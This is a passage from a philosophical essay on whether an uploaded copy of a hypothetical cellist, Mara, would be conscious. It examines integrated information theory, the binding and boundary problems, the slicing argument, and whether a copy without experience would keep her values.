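Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, adapts Chalmers's replacement argument to IIT. In his version, tiny robots send each neuron's inputs to an external computer, which calculates the output, because robots that replaced the neurons on the spot might preserve the feedback loops. The connections between replaced neurons also move into the software. The subject is Tononi, who does not know about the procedure. At the end, a simulation that Shanahan calls Twin Tononi controls his body. The twin continues to defend IIT and insist that it is conscious.

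Somebody then shows the twin what is inside its head. The twin could refuse to believe the evidence, concede that it is not conscious, or stop opposing functionalism. Shanahan expects the third response, because Tononi regards his own consciousness as the one thing he knows for certain, and the twin's processing would lead it to the same conviction. But the twin's change of mind would be no better evidence than any other testimony from an upload.

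Shanahan also assumes that IIT makes Tononi's experience fade gradually as the neurons are replaced, but the theory allows a more abrupt change. Tononi and Koch predict that if surgeons slowly reduced the traffic between the brain's two hemispheres, a single experience would at some point split into two. The integrated information of the whole brain would decline smoothly until it fell below that of one hemisphere, and the complex would then change all at once. This weakens one premise of the fading qualia argument, because under such a law a tiny physical change could produce a sudden change in experience.

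In another version, captors torture the twin and then restore Tononi's biological brain, updated with everything the twin had stored. Tononi remembers the torture and complains. According to IIT, nobody felt the pain, although his memories of it are now distressing. Shanahan imagines offering him $10,000 to go through it again, this time with the memories wiped before his biological brain takes over. A convinced believer in IIT should accept, since he would neither feel the pain nor remember it, but Shanahan doubts that anybody would. He is probably right, but a refusal would not show that the person secretly rejects IIT. Someone 95 per cent sure of the theory could still refuse because of the 5 per cent chance of being tortured.

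Shanahan's objection about self-knowledge is stronger. IIT starts from each person's certainty that they are conscious, and attributes this consciousness to their brain's high Φ. But nobody calculates their own Φ before saying that they are conscious. Matching chains of cause and effect lead Tononi and the twin to make the claim, and Shanahan argues that Φ plays no part in either chain. He therefore sees no reason to count Tononi's claim as knowledge and the twin's as a mistake.

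Tononi and Boly hold that only what exists for itself can truly cause anything, so a conscious person, not their separate neurons, causes what they do. On this view the two chains differ, because Tononi speaks as a whole and the twin's words come from many unconnected parts. But this reply relies on IIT's own account of what exists, and the twin would offer the same reply. It may satisfy someone who already accepts the theory, but it gives a doubter little reason to trust one speaker over the other. The slicing argument, which concerns how many experiences a machine would have, also counts against IIT.

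### Evidence from human brains

IIT explains some puzzling facts about the brain. Tononi and Koch point out that the cerebellum contains about 80 per cent of the brain's neurons, yet people who lose most of it do not report any loss of consciousness. The cerebellum consists of modules that work largely independently, so the theory predicts little integrated information there. During some epileptic seizures, neurons across the brain fire together intensely and the person loses consciousness. IIT requires a large range of possible states as well as integration, and that range collapses during a seizure.

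The theory also inspired a clinical test. Doctors stimulate the brain with a magnetic pulse and record the electrical response at the scalp. In conscious people the response is widespread and complicated, whereas in deep sleep or under many anaesthetics it is local or uniform. The perturbational complexity index measures how hard the response is to compress. Marshall and colleagues describe it as the most accurate clinical marker of consciousness and count it as a success for IIT. But the index does not measure Φ, and other theories can also explain why complicated, widespread activity would accompany consciousness. If Mara's technicians applied a simulated pulse to her upload, an accurate emulation would produce the same complicated response as her brain, even on a computer with almost no integrated information.

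In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a direct test of IIT against global neuronal workspace theory. Workspace theory holds that a person becomes conscious of information when the brain broadcasts it widely, with an important role for the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead. The test was an adversarial collaboration, in which supporters of rival theories agree beforehand on what each one predicts. The researchers showed 256 people clearly visible images for varying lengths of time and recorded their brain activity with magnetic resonance imaging, magnetic sensors outside the head and electrodes inside it. IIT predicted that areas towards the back of the brain would carry the content of the experience and stay active and synchronised for as long as the image lasted. Workspace theory predicted that the prefrontal cortex would carry the content, with a burst of activity when the image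 appeared and another when it vanished.

Neither theory did well on every prediction. Activity in visual areas at the back of the brain lasted as long as the image, as IIT predicted, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchronisation that IIT also required. Frontal areas carried information about some aspects of what people saw but not others. The researchers also generally did not find the second burst that workspace theory predicted.

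These results provide very little evidence about computers. The experiment tested only humans, and the researchers compared the location and timing of brain activity without calculating Φ. Even if all of IIT's predictions had been correct, the theory could still be wrong that a simulated brain lacks experience, because an accurate simulation would show the same activity in the same simulated areas. The experiment matters to Mara only indirectly. Marshall and colleagues say that confidence in what IIT implies about machines should depend on how well the theory has done in human tests, and its results in this one were mixed.

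IIT therefore gives Mara a reason to worry about an upload on a conventional computer, but that reason depends on a disputed theory and on extrapolating from a machine of 117 units. IIT also gives her more reason than the other theories did to ask the company which machines will run her upload and whether it may change them later. Suppose the company starts the upload on neuromorphic hardware that meets IIT's requirements, then moves it one night to an ordinary data centre to save money. If IIT is right, Mara's experience ends that night, but the upload would still ring her brother the next evening and tell him, with apparent sincerity, how much it had enjoyed the Bach.

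## The binding problem: whether a digital computer can have one unified experience

When Mara plays a Bach prelude, she hears the notes, feels the string under her finger and sees the page in front of her, all in one experience. Her brain processes the sound, touch and sight in different places, and a computer running her upload would too. The philosopher David Pearce and Andrés Gómez-Emilsson of the Qualia Research Institute, a consciousness research group, argue that a digital computer could process all the same information but never join it into one experience. They think a unified experience requires a physical whole, which they look for in quantum states and electromagnetic fields. Integrated information theory also requires a physical whole, but measures it by causal power.

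### Three problems about unity

Brains have to combine features to use them. Separate groups of neurons respond to colour, shape and movement, yet a person reaches for one red ball. Pearce's *Non-Materialist Physicalism* describes what happens when this fails. People with simultanagnosia can see only one object at a time, and people with cerebral akinetopsia cannot see motion. Computers can combine features too. A robot's program can store "red", "round" and "moving left" in a single record and use it to catch the ball.

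Phenomenal binding, the joining of many features into one experience of one subject, is harder to explain. If one musician only heard the prelude and another only felt the string, both sensations would occur, but nobody would have them together, as Mara does. It isn't obvious that storing two items in one record, or sending a signal from one to the other, would join them into one experience.

The boundary problem is to explain what determines where one subject's experience ends. In *Don’t forget the boundary problem!*, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023) credit the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg with the first detailed statement of it, in 1998, and divide it into five questions. Why does experience seem to have a sharp edge? Why is Mara the subject, and not some smaller part of her brain? Why does she not merge into something larger, such as the quartet she plays in? Why can she not feel her neighbour's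 headache? How does the boundary move smoothly from one moment to the next? They point out that an answer to the binding problem can easily include too much in one experience. For example, if any two things that affect each other belonged to one experience, Mara, her cello and her audience would all be one subject.

Phenomenal binding and the boundary problem are especially pressing for people who think that experience is intrinsic to physical things. Pearce holds a form of Russellian monism on which the hidden nature of all matter is experience, so he doesn't have to explain how matter without experience could produce any. But if the world consists of tiny separate experiences, which the psychologist William James called "mind-dust", Pearce must explain how some of them combine into Mara. Gómez-Emilsson starts from continuous fields that fill the universe, so he must explain how such a field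 divides into separate subjects. People who think that experience appears only where matter is organised in the right way start with neither problem, and can hope that whatever explains experience will also explain its unity.

### The argument against digital minds

Vinding (2021), in *Mindless Intelligence and Smart Sentience*, an interview with Pearce, sums up the core of the argument in a few steps that Pearce accepts. With the claims about computers added, and leaving open which physical state provides the unity, it runs:

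1. At any moment, a person has one experience with many parts.
2. An experience is identical with something physical.
3. So one unified experience must be one unified physical thing.
4. Separate things do not become one unified physical thing by sending each other signals.
5. A digital computer consists of separate switching events that are connected only by signals.
6. So a digital computer has no unified experience. At most it hosts disconnected specks of experience.

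Pearce supports the fourth premise with examples. If many people prick their fingers at the same moment, no giant mind feels the combined pain, and if each person in a crowd hears one note, nobody hears a symphony. He thinks letting the people communicate would not change this. Vinding finds it very hard to believe that lighthouses hundreds of kilometres apart could share a mind by exchanging flashes. These cases resemble Block's nation of people with radios, but Pearce and Vinding go further than Block by identifying physical unity as what the nation lacks.

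The fifth premise is about how engineers design computers. A chip works reliably because each part responds only to the signals on its own wires. Gómez-Emilsson argues in *Digital Sentience* that the machine's overall state therefore never influences its parts, beyond what the parts do to one another. He also finds nothing in the physics of a chip that marks where one pulse of electricity ends and the next begins.

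Pearce's conclusion is compatible with matter having experience. He imagines replacing every 1 and 0 in a running program with a tiny "pixel" of experience. He argues that the pixels would stay separate, however fast or complicated the program was, and calls the result a micro-experiential zombie. In his conference slides, *Extending The Hedonistic Imperative Beyond Biology*, Pearce (2026) applies the term to any emulation of a whole brain on a digital computer. On this view, Mara's upload would be a zombie even if its circuits were full of experience, because the upload as a whole would experience nothing.

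### An upload that behaves perfectly

Pearce thinks that binding is extremely useful to animals. He told Vinding that a creature with only separate specks of experience would risk starving or being eaten. In the abstract of a 2010 talk at the Tucson conference *Toward a Science of Consciousness*, he predicted that digital computers would never efficiently perform complex real-world tasks that require binding. In his 2026 slides, he expects machines to become "quasi-superintelligences" without having minds, and he allows that programmers can find ways to do without binding. So a well-behaved upload would not refute him, but each difficult task that digital machines learn to do well makes it less likely that the task requires unified experience.

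In *Integrated Information Theory and the Phenomenal Binding Problem*, Percy and Gómez-Emilsson (2025) accept that many separate experiences in parallel could conceivably do the same information processing as one unified experience. If so, an upload could behave exactly like Mara without binding, and would still say it had heard the notes and felt the string as parts of one experience.

This fits awkwardly with another of Gómez-Emilsson's claims, that the unity of experience has effects. He argues that if it had none, we could not talk about it and evolution would not have made use of it. If he is right, some physical process in Mara's brain both unifies her experience and influences what her neurons do. An upload without that process might behave oddly, but engineers could calculate the effects of the process and add them to the program. In *Digital Sentience Requires Solving the Boundary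 Problem* (2022), Gómez-Emilsson grants that a digital computer could approximate the relevant physical behaviour, though inefficiently, but says it would still lack the unified states. The upload would then have numbers describing the unity of Mara's experience without having that unity itself. As in the dispute over whether a simulated storm is wet, whether this matters depends on whether simulating a process can be enough to reproduce it.

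### Cutting a computer in two

In 2022 Gómez-Emilsson and Percy published the slicing argument, a thought experiment about how many experiences a conscious computer would have. They aimed it at every theory on which the right computation or causal structure is enough for experience, whatever the machine is made of.

They imagine a computer that runs on water. A stream in a pipe stands for 1 and an empty pipe stands for 0. In one kind of gate, two pipes point towards each other above a cup. If both are running, the streams collide and fall into the cup, which feeds the output pipe. If only one is running, its stream shoots past the cup and down a drain. The output is therefore 1 only if both inputs are 1, which makes this an AND gate. If the output pipe and the drain change places, the output is 1 only if exactly one input is 1, and the gate is an XOR gate. Connecting the two kinds, with one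 input of the XOR gate always running, gives

NAND(a, b) = XOR(1, AND(a, b)),

which is 0 if a and b are both 1, and 1 otherwise. Engineers can build any digital circuit out of NAND gates. A cup that slowly fills and then empties itself at regular intervals can serve as the clock. With enough pipes, and a great deal of patience, such a machine could run Mara's upload.

Now suppose that every pipe, gate and tank has a slot along its middle. When somebody presses a button, a thin sheet slides into each slot and divides the water into two streams that flow side by side. Each stream is thinner but still counts as 1. There are now two complete computers, running the same program on the same inputs. Neither affects the other, and dye added to one doesn't reach the other. Pressing the button again withdraws the sheets, and the two computers become one, with the same amount of water throughout.

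If the machine had an experience before the cut, a computational theory needs a way to count the experiences afterwards. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy consider two main options, which are to count running computers or to count distinct computations, so that two machines doing exactly the same thing share one experience. The second option needs a further rule for what happens if the two halves start to differ, for example because one receives a slightly different sound.

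| What the theory counts | Experiences just after the cut | Experiences once the halves differ |
|---|---|---|
| Running computers | Two | Two |
| Different computations, where any difference matters | One | Two, from the first tiny difference |
| Different computations, where differences matter by degrees | One | Something between one and two |
| Different computations, where only large differences matter | One | One until the difference passes a threshold, then two |

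If the theory counts computers, anybody can create a rich experience by inserting a sheet that divides a water computer in two. Ten rounds of cutting, each dividing every existing computer, would produce 1,024 experiences from the same water. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy call this a consciousness-multiplying exploit. If the theory counts computations instead, the cut itself doesn't add an experience, but if any difference between the halves matters, one misplaced drop will add one later. Requiring the difference to reach a threshold only delays the jump from one experience to two. If differences matter by degrees, the theory has to explain what a fraction of a subject would be, and which half supplies it, since each half differs equally from the other. Counting computations also implies that two identical machines on different continents share a single experience.

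The best reply is to accept that if splitting a computer produces two computers, there are two experiences, even though no material has been added. Splitting a thick rope lengthwise also makes two ropes without adding any hemp, and nobody finds this mysterious. Functionalists have little reason to share Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's intuition that the amount of experience should depend somehow on the amount of physical material, since they never thought that thicker wires would give a computer more experience.

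Two difficulties remain, and one is especially awkward for Chalmers, who ruled out sudden jumps in experience in his replacement argument. If the sheets went in slowly, one experience would have to become two at some point. He could answer that the machine's functioning changes too, because the halves stop affecting each other. But they stop gradually, as the last leaks close, so he would still have to accept either a sudden jump or a stage with no definite number of experiences.

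It is also hard to say why the uncut machine was only one computer. Half the water would have been enough to run the program, so there may already have been two computers side by side. A functionalist can say that the two halves were one computer because their water mixed, but then has to say how much mixing is enough. The same question arises for electronic computers, in which many electrons carry each signal. If the company ran every step of Mara's upload on two processors to catch errors, it would need an answer before it could tell her whether she was buying one conscious upload or two.

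The slicing argument therefore shows that computational theories lack an agreed rule for counting experiences, but it gives no reason to think the right number is zero. Brains might raise similar puzzles if surgeons could split every neuron lengthwise into two working neurons. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy expect a theory based on physical fields to handle such cases better, because each half would have less energy than the whole and perhaps less experience, but this would be an advantage only if such a theory were correct.

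### Electromagnetic fields

Electric currents in neurons produce an electromagnetic field, which has a strength and a direction at every point in and around the brain. Several researchers, including Johnjoe McFadden and Susan Pockett, think experience is located in this field. Unlike a collection of cells, a field has no gaps between its parts, so it seems well suited to combining information from all over the brain.

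Hunt and Jones (2023), in *Fields or firings?*, argue that the brain's electromagnetic field does more than accompany the firing of neurons. If the field had no more effect on experience than a train's whistle has on its engine, they say, interfering with it should not change anyone's experience. But researchers can change people's experience by applying magnetic pulses or weak currents to the head. These techniques also change how neurons fire, however, so someone who thinks that only the firing matters would expect the same results. A better test would alter the field while leaving the firing unchanged and check whether the person's experience differed, but the person could hardly report a difference without some change in firing.

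Fields also have no obvious edges, and the brain's field weakens rapidly with distance but never drops to zero. McFadden has suggested that the conductive fluid around the brain shields it from outside fields. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy reply that removing the fluid from two neighbouring brains should then merge two people into one. The philosopher Mostyn Jones, who co-wrote *Fields or firings?*, locates experience only in strong, very local fields, which fade before they reach anyone else's head. But a brain contains many such fields, and he would have to explain why a person seems to be only one of them.

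Gómez-Emilsson looks for a boundary in the field's topology, meaning the features that survive stretching and bending, such as whether a shape is in one piece. He uses the example of a balloon animal, in which a few twists divide one balloon into separate chambers. Each chamber vibrates at frequencies that depend on its entire shape, so the vibration at any point carries information about the whole chamber. If a field can form closed pockets in a comparable way, each pocket might be one subject. Its boundary would be sharp, and observers moving at different speeds would agree on where it was.

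He thinks such pockets could also be useful. A soap film stretched between three pegs settles almost immediately into the shortest set of links between them, without any calculation. The brain might similarly solve problems by letting a pocket of its field settle. Changes in a field's topology can have large physical effects. In solar flares, for instance, magnetic field lines break and reconnect, releasing enormous amounts of energy.

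The proposal is still incomplete. Gómez-Emilsson wrote in 2022 that his group had no leading candidate for the topological feature that separates one subject from another. In 2023 he and Percy outlined simulations and experiments to test the idea. Until someone finds a pocket of the right size in a living brain, and shows that it appears and disappears with consciousness, the idea explains only how a physical boundary could be sharp. It doesn't entirely exclude computers, because chips have electromagnetic fields too. Gómez-Emilsson answers that engineers design chips so that any such pockets would have no influence on the computation. A data centre running Mara's upload might therefore contain experiences, but they would be unrelated to the music the upload played or anything it said.

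### Quantum coherence

Pearce proposes that unity comes from quantum superposition instead. A particle in a superposition is in a combination of states that would ordinarily exclude each other, such as being in two places. A superposition is one state of the system, and physicists cannot treat it as a list of separate facts about its parts. Pearce suggests that when Mara sees her cello, the neurons that respond to its colour, edges and position are briefly in a superposition, and that this single physical state is her unified experience of the cello.

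The main difficulty is decoherence. When a quantum system interacts with its surroundings, the combined states quickly lose the exact relation to one another that made them detectable as a superposition. Brains are warm and wet, so this happens almost immediately. Pearce relies on calculations by the physicist Max Tegmark, which imply that superpositions of neurons last between about 10⁻¹³ and 10⁻²⁰ seconds. Neurons take about a thousandth of a second to fire, which is about ten billion times longer than even the longest-lived superposition. Most scientists who have considered the matter conclude that quantum coherence has nothing to do with thought.

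Pearce accepts the calculations but rejects the conclusion. He compares experience to a film, which looks continuous but is made of separate frames. A brain would go through at least 10¹³ quantum frames per second, and each frame would be a complete, unified scene. To explain why the frames show cellos and not random noise, he appeals to quantum Darwinism, the physicist Wojciech Zurek's theory that some quantum states survive contact with their surroundings better than others. Pearce admits that he has not worked out how this would happen in a brain.

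Pearce's answer also seems to weaken his case against computers. A single note on the cello can last a second, and Gómez-Emilsson and Percy give hearing a note as an example of a moment that we experience as a whole. On Pearce's view, that second contains at least ten trillion separate physical states. If so many successive states can amount to hearing one note, a functionalist may ask why separate events in a computer could not also amount to one experience. Pearce could reply that each state already contains the impression of a note that has lasted for some time. He says that his theory is meant to explain only unity at an instant, and he regards a self that lasts through time as a fiction.

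A second problem is that the matter in a computer chip also goes through very brief superpositions. Pearce says these do not matter, because a program can run only if each bit behaves as a definite 1 or 0. But neuroscientists generally describe the behavior of neurons as equally definite. To distinguish brains from computers, Pearce needs superpositions to serve a function in brains, and no experiment has shown that they do.

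He proposes an experiment that could prove him wrong. It would look for interference, the pattern by which physicists recognise a superposition, in networks of living neurons in a dish. If the pattern matched what the network was processing, his theory would gain strong support, and if it was only noise, the theory would be false. The experiment would be extremely demanding, and he does not expect a result soon. In his 2026 slides he advises people to believe what he says about digital zombies only if such an experiment succeeds.

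Pearce and Gómez-Emilsson agree about digital computers, but their own theories of consciousness conflict. Pearce holds that decoherence is never quite complete and that the whole universe is in a single superposition, so the boundaries between subjects seem to be a matter of degree. Gómez-Emilsson insists that they must be sharp. He argues that if sensation A belongs to the same experience as B, and B to the same experience as C, then A must belong to the same experience as C, and that a blurred boundary would break this rule.

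### Unity as a kind of organisation

Many functionalists would say that the unity of experience is a matter of causal organisation. On this view, the sound of the prelude and the feel of the string belong to one experience because Mara can compare them, remember them together and use both to decide how to move her bow. The broadcasting that workspace theory describes is one way this could work. An upload with Mara's functional organisation would have the same connections, and so the same unity.

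This gives functionalists an answer to Pearce's examples. Nothing in the group of people who prick their fingers uses all their pains together, so the group is not one subject. If the group were organised like Block's nation, something in it would use them together, and functionalists already deny that the nation's strangeness shows that it has no mind.

Tegmark sees no binding problem. BLTC Research, Pearce's website, quotes a passage in which Tegmark compares thoughts to waves on the ocean. The water only bobs up and down, yet a wave lasts as it travels across it. Tegmark suggests that thoughts are similar but much more complicated patterns in the brain's network. Pearce replies that Tegmark has assumed what he needs to explain, because the ocean we see is already a unified scene in somebody's mind. He says the same about video game characters. A character looks like one thing to the player,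 but the screen contains only separate dots, and the unity is in the player's experience.

Pearce is right that some things are unified only for an observer, but the upload's records of the sound and the string would jointly affect its bowing whether or not anyone was watching. A functionalist will say that this is all unity requires, and Pearce will say that it is only feature binding. The examples do not show which view is correct.

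The boundary problem is harder for functionalists. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy point out that causal connections do not stop at the skull, since a person typing and the keyboard affect each other. Functionalists could draw the line where connections become much weaker, but they would have to specify how much weaker, and some connections inside the brain are weak too. They can reply that a subject has a vague edge, as a storm does. They would then have to reject Gómez-Emilsson's rule about A, B and C, or say that it holds only for sensations that clearly belong to the experience. Someone who shares Chalmers's view that experience has no borderline cases will find it harder to accept a vague edge.

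The argument against digital minds also depends on contested claims about what experience is. A dualist such as Chalmers rejects the second premise, and can suppose that a law of nature gives one unified experience to any system with the right organisation. Pearce objects that this abandons physicalism, but physicalists need not accept his conclusion either. If an experience is one thing and is identical with a physical process, that process must also be one thing, but it need not be a single quantum state or an unbroken field. A string quartet gives one performance, although the four players are separate and interact only by listening to and watching one another. Pearce would say that the performance is one thing only to the audience. That reply relies on his claim that nothing is truly one thing unless it is one thing in fundamental physics, which is also the main support for his argument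 against digital minds.

This argument gives Mara a weaker reason for doubt than the biological theories do, because it requires more assumptions and nobody has yet detected the physical unity she is supposed to have. If it is right, though, she would need a different kind of machine, because a more detailed scan or a better program would not help. The company could not design that machine yet, because Pearce and Gómez-Emilsson disagree about which physical state it would have to reproduce.

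## Whether a copy without experience would have the person's values

Suppose one of these doubts about computers is correct, and Mara's upload is a functional zombie, which behaves exactly as she would have but has no experience. Whether it still has her values depends partly on whether valuing requires experience. It also depends on what Mara values, because some of the things that matter to her are experiences.

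### Valuing as a pattern of choice

On the simplest account, valuing something means being disposed to act and think in certain ways. Mogensen (2024), in *Desire-Fulfilment and Consciousness*, describes an influential view of this kind about desire. It defines a desire, without reference to experience, as a state that combines with a person's beliefs to produce behaviour likely to bring about what the person desires. For example, Mara wants her brother to eat properly and believes that his fridge is empty, so she goes shopping.

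Valuing takes more than desire, since people can want things they do not value. A smoker who is trying to quit wants a cigarette, but plans how to resist the craving and regrets giving in. An account of valuing therefore has to include deliberation and regret as well as action. Mara turns down a foreign tour because her brother could not manage alone, and if she forgets to ring him, she broods about it the next day. Her upload would also weigh the tour against her brother's needs, turn it down, and go over the missed call the next day. If valuing is this pattern, a functional duplicate of Mara has all her values because it reproduces the pattern.

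Ordinary desires give this account some support, because most of what people want at any moment does not affect their experience. Mogensen's example is his own wish for a holiday in the Seychelles, which he has all the time but only occasionally thinks about. Similarly, Mara still cares about her brother while she is in a dreamless sleep. Searle and some others reply that a desire must at least be able to become conscious, and the upload's desires never could. Mogensen thinks most philosophers disagree with them, but he assumes this majority view without defending it.

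However, on this account, too many things may have values. Some philosophers argue that a business can literally have beliefs and desires that belong to none of its members. The company that sells uploads may want to keep its customers, and it can plan how to keep them and hold meetings about why some left. Few people would say that it cares about its customers as Mara cares about her brother. A defender can answer that the company has only a crude version of the pattern. When Mara's brother is ill, her playing suffers, and she cannot follow a conversation while she waits for his test results. Her upload would have these dispositions too, and the company has nothing like them. But this answer relies on signs of emotion, which suggests that caring requires emotion.

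### Whether caring has to be felt

In his book *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures who live rooted to the ground and take a deep interest in the weather. They hope for sun, and they are pleased when it comes and disappointed when it does not. But they cannot move or speak, and they have no disposition to behave in any way. If such creatures are possible, a being can want something without any tendency to act on the desire. Strawson concluded that desire is more closely connected with being pleased or displeased than with action.

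The Weather Watchers have feelings but no behaviour, which makes them almost the reverse of a zombie upload. They show at most that desire does not require action, not that it requires feeling. A functionalist can also still point to causes and effects inside the creature. A Weather Watcher's hope for sun directs its attention to gaps in the cloud and lowers its mood when rain starts, and a functional duplicate would have the same internal causes and effects.

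Mogensen reaches a similar conclusion about emotion from everyday cases, using a distinction he takes from the philosophers Wayne Sumner and Chris Heathwood. People have what he calls a behavioural desire for whatever they are motivated to bring about, but an attitudinal desire only for what appeals to them. To reduce the deficit, President George H. W. Bush accepted some of his opponents' demands, explaining, "I didn't want to, but felt I had to." He was motivated to accept them, but the prospect didn't appeal to him. Mogensen proposes that an attitudinal desire involves a positive affective state directed at its object, or a disposition to have one. Affective states include emotions and moods.

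Mogensen is asking which desires make a person's life go better when fulfilled, but his distinction also helps with valuing. A sister who visited her brother only out of duty would have the behavioural desire without the attitudinal one, and many people would say she did not really care about him. But caring can't require constant emotion. If Mara became so depressed that she felt nothing when she rang her brother, but kept ringing, it would be harsh to say she no longer cared. She would still be disposed to feel something once she recovered, and Mogensen's proposal allows for that.

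If having values requires affect, a zombie upload can have them only if affect can occur without experience. The philosopher Eden Lin thinks that attitudinal desires partly consist of feeling a certain way about their objects. Freud believed in unconscious wishes but thought unconscious emotions were impossible. Mogensen reports that many philosophers and psychologists now think emotions can be unconscious. Jesse Prinz, for example, thinks emotions track things like danger and loss by registering changes in the body, such as a faster heartbeat, and it isn't obvious that this requires experience.

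In one of Mogensen's examples, a driver loses control of her car. She concentrates so completely on steering that she notices how terrified she was only after the car stops, when she sees how deeply her fingernails have dug into the wheel. Her fear may have been unconscious, but this interpretation depends on the disputed claim that people are conscious only of what they attend to. She may instead have felt the fear without thinking about it.

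Experiments by the psychologists Kent Berridge and Piotr Winkielman provide better evidence. The researchers showed people happy, neutral or angry faces too briefly to be seen consciously. The faces did not change how people said they felt, even though they were asked to attend to their feelings. But thirsty participants who had been shown happy faces then poured and drank more of a lemon-lime drink than those shown angry ones. The researchers concluded that the faces had caused affective reactions that the participants could not detect. Critics suggest that the participants had conscious feelings that were too faint or brief to notice.

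Even if the researchers are right, the reactions were weak and occurred in people who were conscious of much else. Nobody has produced strong unconscious emotions in a laboratory, let alone a sister's lasting love for her brother in a being that has never felt anything. The experiments make it reasonable to take unfelt affect seriously, but they don't show that the upload's concern for Mara's brother would be love. The claim that it would be love rests mainly on a theory of what emotions do.

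Theories like Prinz's also create a practical problem for the company. If emotions register the state of the body, an emulated brain needs a body to register. Mogensen points out that many otherwise different theories of emotion share this requirement, and that current chatbots might not meet it because they have no bodies. Mara's upload will have an artificial body, but if that body has no heartbeat or stomach and the program does not simulate them, the upload will lack much of the input that her emotions depended on. It might then lose affect for a reason unrelated to consciousness. Mogensen wonders whether these theories are too closely modelled on animals to apply to machines, but the company would be safer simulating the bodily signals.

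### Whether thoughts need experience to be about anything

On a more radical view, the upload would lack even behavioural desires. Mara can value her brother only if she can think about him, and some philosophers hold that thoughts get their content from experience. Horgan and Tienson (2002) reject the common view that experience is separate from intentionality, the directedness of a mental state towards something. They defend what they call phenomenal intentionality, a kind of content that experience alone determines.

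Horgan and Tienson argue that a conscious thought has a felt character that cannot be separated from what the thought is about. For example, a person can hear "Visiting relatives can be boring" as a remark about relatives who come to stay or about going to see them. The sounds are the same, but the experience of hearing the sentence differs with the meaning. Similarly, two people who listen to the same speech have different experiences if only one of them knows the language.

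Horgan and Tienson then imagine a being whose experience has always exactly matched yours. It might be a brain in a vat, and everything it seems to see might be an illusion. If you both have the experience of believing that a picture is hanging crooked on the wall behind you, they say that you both have that belief. Either belief is true only if a picture really is hanging crooked there. Since the two of you may share nothing except your experience, experience must be enough to give the beliefs this content.

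A thought about a particular person also requires some connection with that person. The brain in the vat can have thoughts that seem to be about Bill Clinton, but they do not refer to him because it has never had any contact with him. Horgan and Tienson accept that reference depends on such connections, but they hold that the content supplied by experience comes first, because it determines what somebody would have to be like for the thought to refer to him.

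They do not discuss zombies, but if they are right that all content depends on the content that experience supplies, then Mara's upload has no thoughts. People who hear it say "I'm worried about my brother" would understand the sentence, but the upload would mean nothing by it. Because it would have no beliefs, it could not even be mistaken about being conscious, and it would not know that her brother exists, even while getting his shopping.

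The argument from matching experience is meant to show that experience is enough for content. It does not show that experience is necessary, which the claim about the upload requires. A functionalist can say that the upload's states are about Mara's brother because of what they do and where they came from. They derive from Mara's dealings with him, change when he falls ill, and lead the upload to his flat rather than a stranger's. Horgan and Tienson reply that such theories leave out the most basic kind of content. That may be true of people, but it does not follow that a system without that kind of content would have none at all.

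Bailey and Richards (2013), in *Horgan and Tienson on phenomenology and intentionality*, question even the positive part of the argument. Experience can determine what thoughts are about only if the two vary together in the right way, and Bailey and Richards argue that nobody has shown that they do. They find too little reason to think that experience determines the beliefs people form from perception, and they doubt that it determines the content of any thoughts that go beyond perception. Mara's concern for her brother when he is in another city is one such thought.

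A milder version of the view concerns a being with only some of a person's experience. In *The Value of Cognitive Experience*, Lennon asks readers to imagine losing all experience of thinking and understanding halfway through a dinner party. They could still taste the wine and hear their friends' voices, but would no longer experience getting a joke or following a conversation. Lennon calls such a person a cognitive zombie and argues that experiences of thought greatly expand what a person can consciously want or enjoy. Without them, people would lose much of what they value about friendship and intellectual achievement but could keep the pleasures of the senses.

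If an upload were a cognitive zombie, Mara might keep some of her pleasure in the sound of a cello but lose her conscious concern for her brother, which depends on understanding who he is and what he needs. Lennon assumes that thinking has its own kind of experience, distinct from inner speech and mental images, and philosophers dispute this. Still, the case suggests that a person who loses part of her experience need not lose her simplest pleasures first.

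The most reasonable of these views seems to be that valuing requires affect, but that the affect can be unfelt. This view explains why Mara values her brother's welfare while a company only pursues its goals, and it doesn't depend on the contested claim that thought is impossible without experience. If it is right, a zombie upload with Mara's emotional dispositions and the necessary bodily signals would value her brother's welfare. Anyone who thinks that caring must be felt will disagree, and the evidence does not show that they are wrong.

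### When the thing valued is an experience

Even if the upload can value things, it may be unable to get what it values. This depends on whether the thing valued is itself an experience:

| | Mara values something other than an experience | Mara values having or avoiding an experience |
|---|---|---|
| **Valuing does not need experience** | The upload values her brother's welfare and can protect it. | The upload wants to hear Bach but never does, although it reports that it has. It wants to avoid pain but has no pain to avoid. |
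| **Valuing needs experience** | The upload does not value her brother's welfare, but it still looks after him. | The upload values neither. It hears nothing and feels no pain. |

Mara's concern for her brother is the value most likely to survive, since the upload can give him food and company. But if she also wants him to have a sister who feels love for him, the upload can't provide that. Her brother may want that too. If the upload tells him that it misses him, he may be pleased only because he believes that it does.

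People usually find out when their wishes go unfulfilled. Someone who misses the train to a concert, for example, knows that she has missed it. But when the wish to hear Bach goes unfulfilled in the upload, everything by which Mara can tell that she has heard the music would still occur, so the upload would put the recording away with no reason to suspect that anything had gone wrong.

The upload's wish to avoid pain would also be satisfied automatically, because it would never be in pain, even if it touched a hot stove. Pulling its hand away would still be useful, because the stove could damage its artificial body. But the upload would also turn down a harmless medical procedure that Mara would have found agonising, and it would pay for painkillers that altered its processing without relieving any suffering.

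These errors could harm the value that survives. Mara often had to choose between her brother and her own comfort, and the upload would make the same choices. It might cancel a visit to him because its shoulder seemed to hurt, or buy a concert ticket with money that he needed. Mara gained some relief or an evening of music from such choices, but the upload would gain neither, and her brother would still miss the visit or the money. Even with a perfect copy of her priorities, the upload would therefore serve her values less well than she did, because it would give weight to experiences that never occurred.

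Many values concern both a person's own experience and what happens in the world. Mara may love Bach partly because of what it is like to hear his music, and partly because she wants the suites to be played well and her pupils to learn them. She could separate these reasons by asking whether she would still want a performance to take place if she were under anaesthetic for all of it. To the extent that she would, a zombie upload could keep pursuing what she valued.

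### What the copy means by "pain"

The table relies on the assumption that when the upload says it wants to avoid pain, it is talking about pain. But it is unclear how a being with no experience could think about experience. *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* (Chalmers 2003) gives an account of thoughts about experience that casts doubt on this assumption. The account starts from Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who knows every relevant physical fact about colour vision but has only ever seen in black and white.

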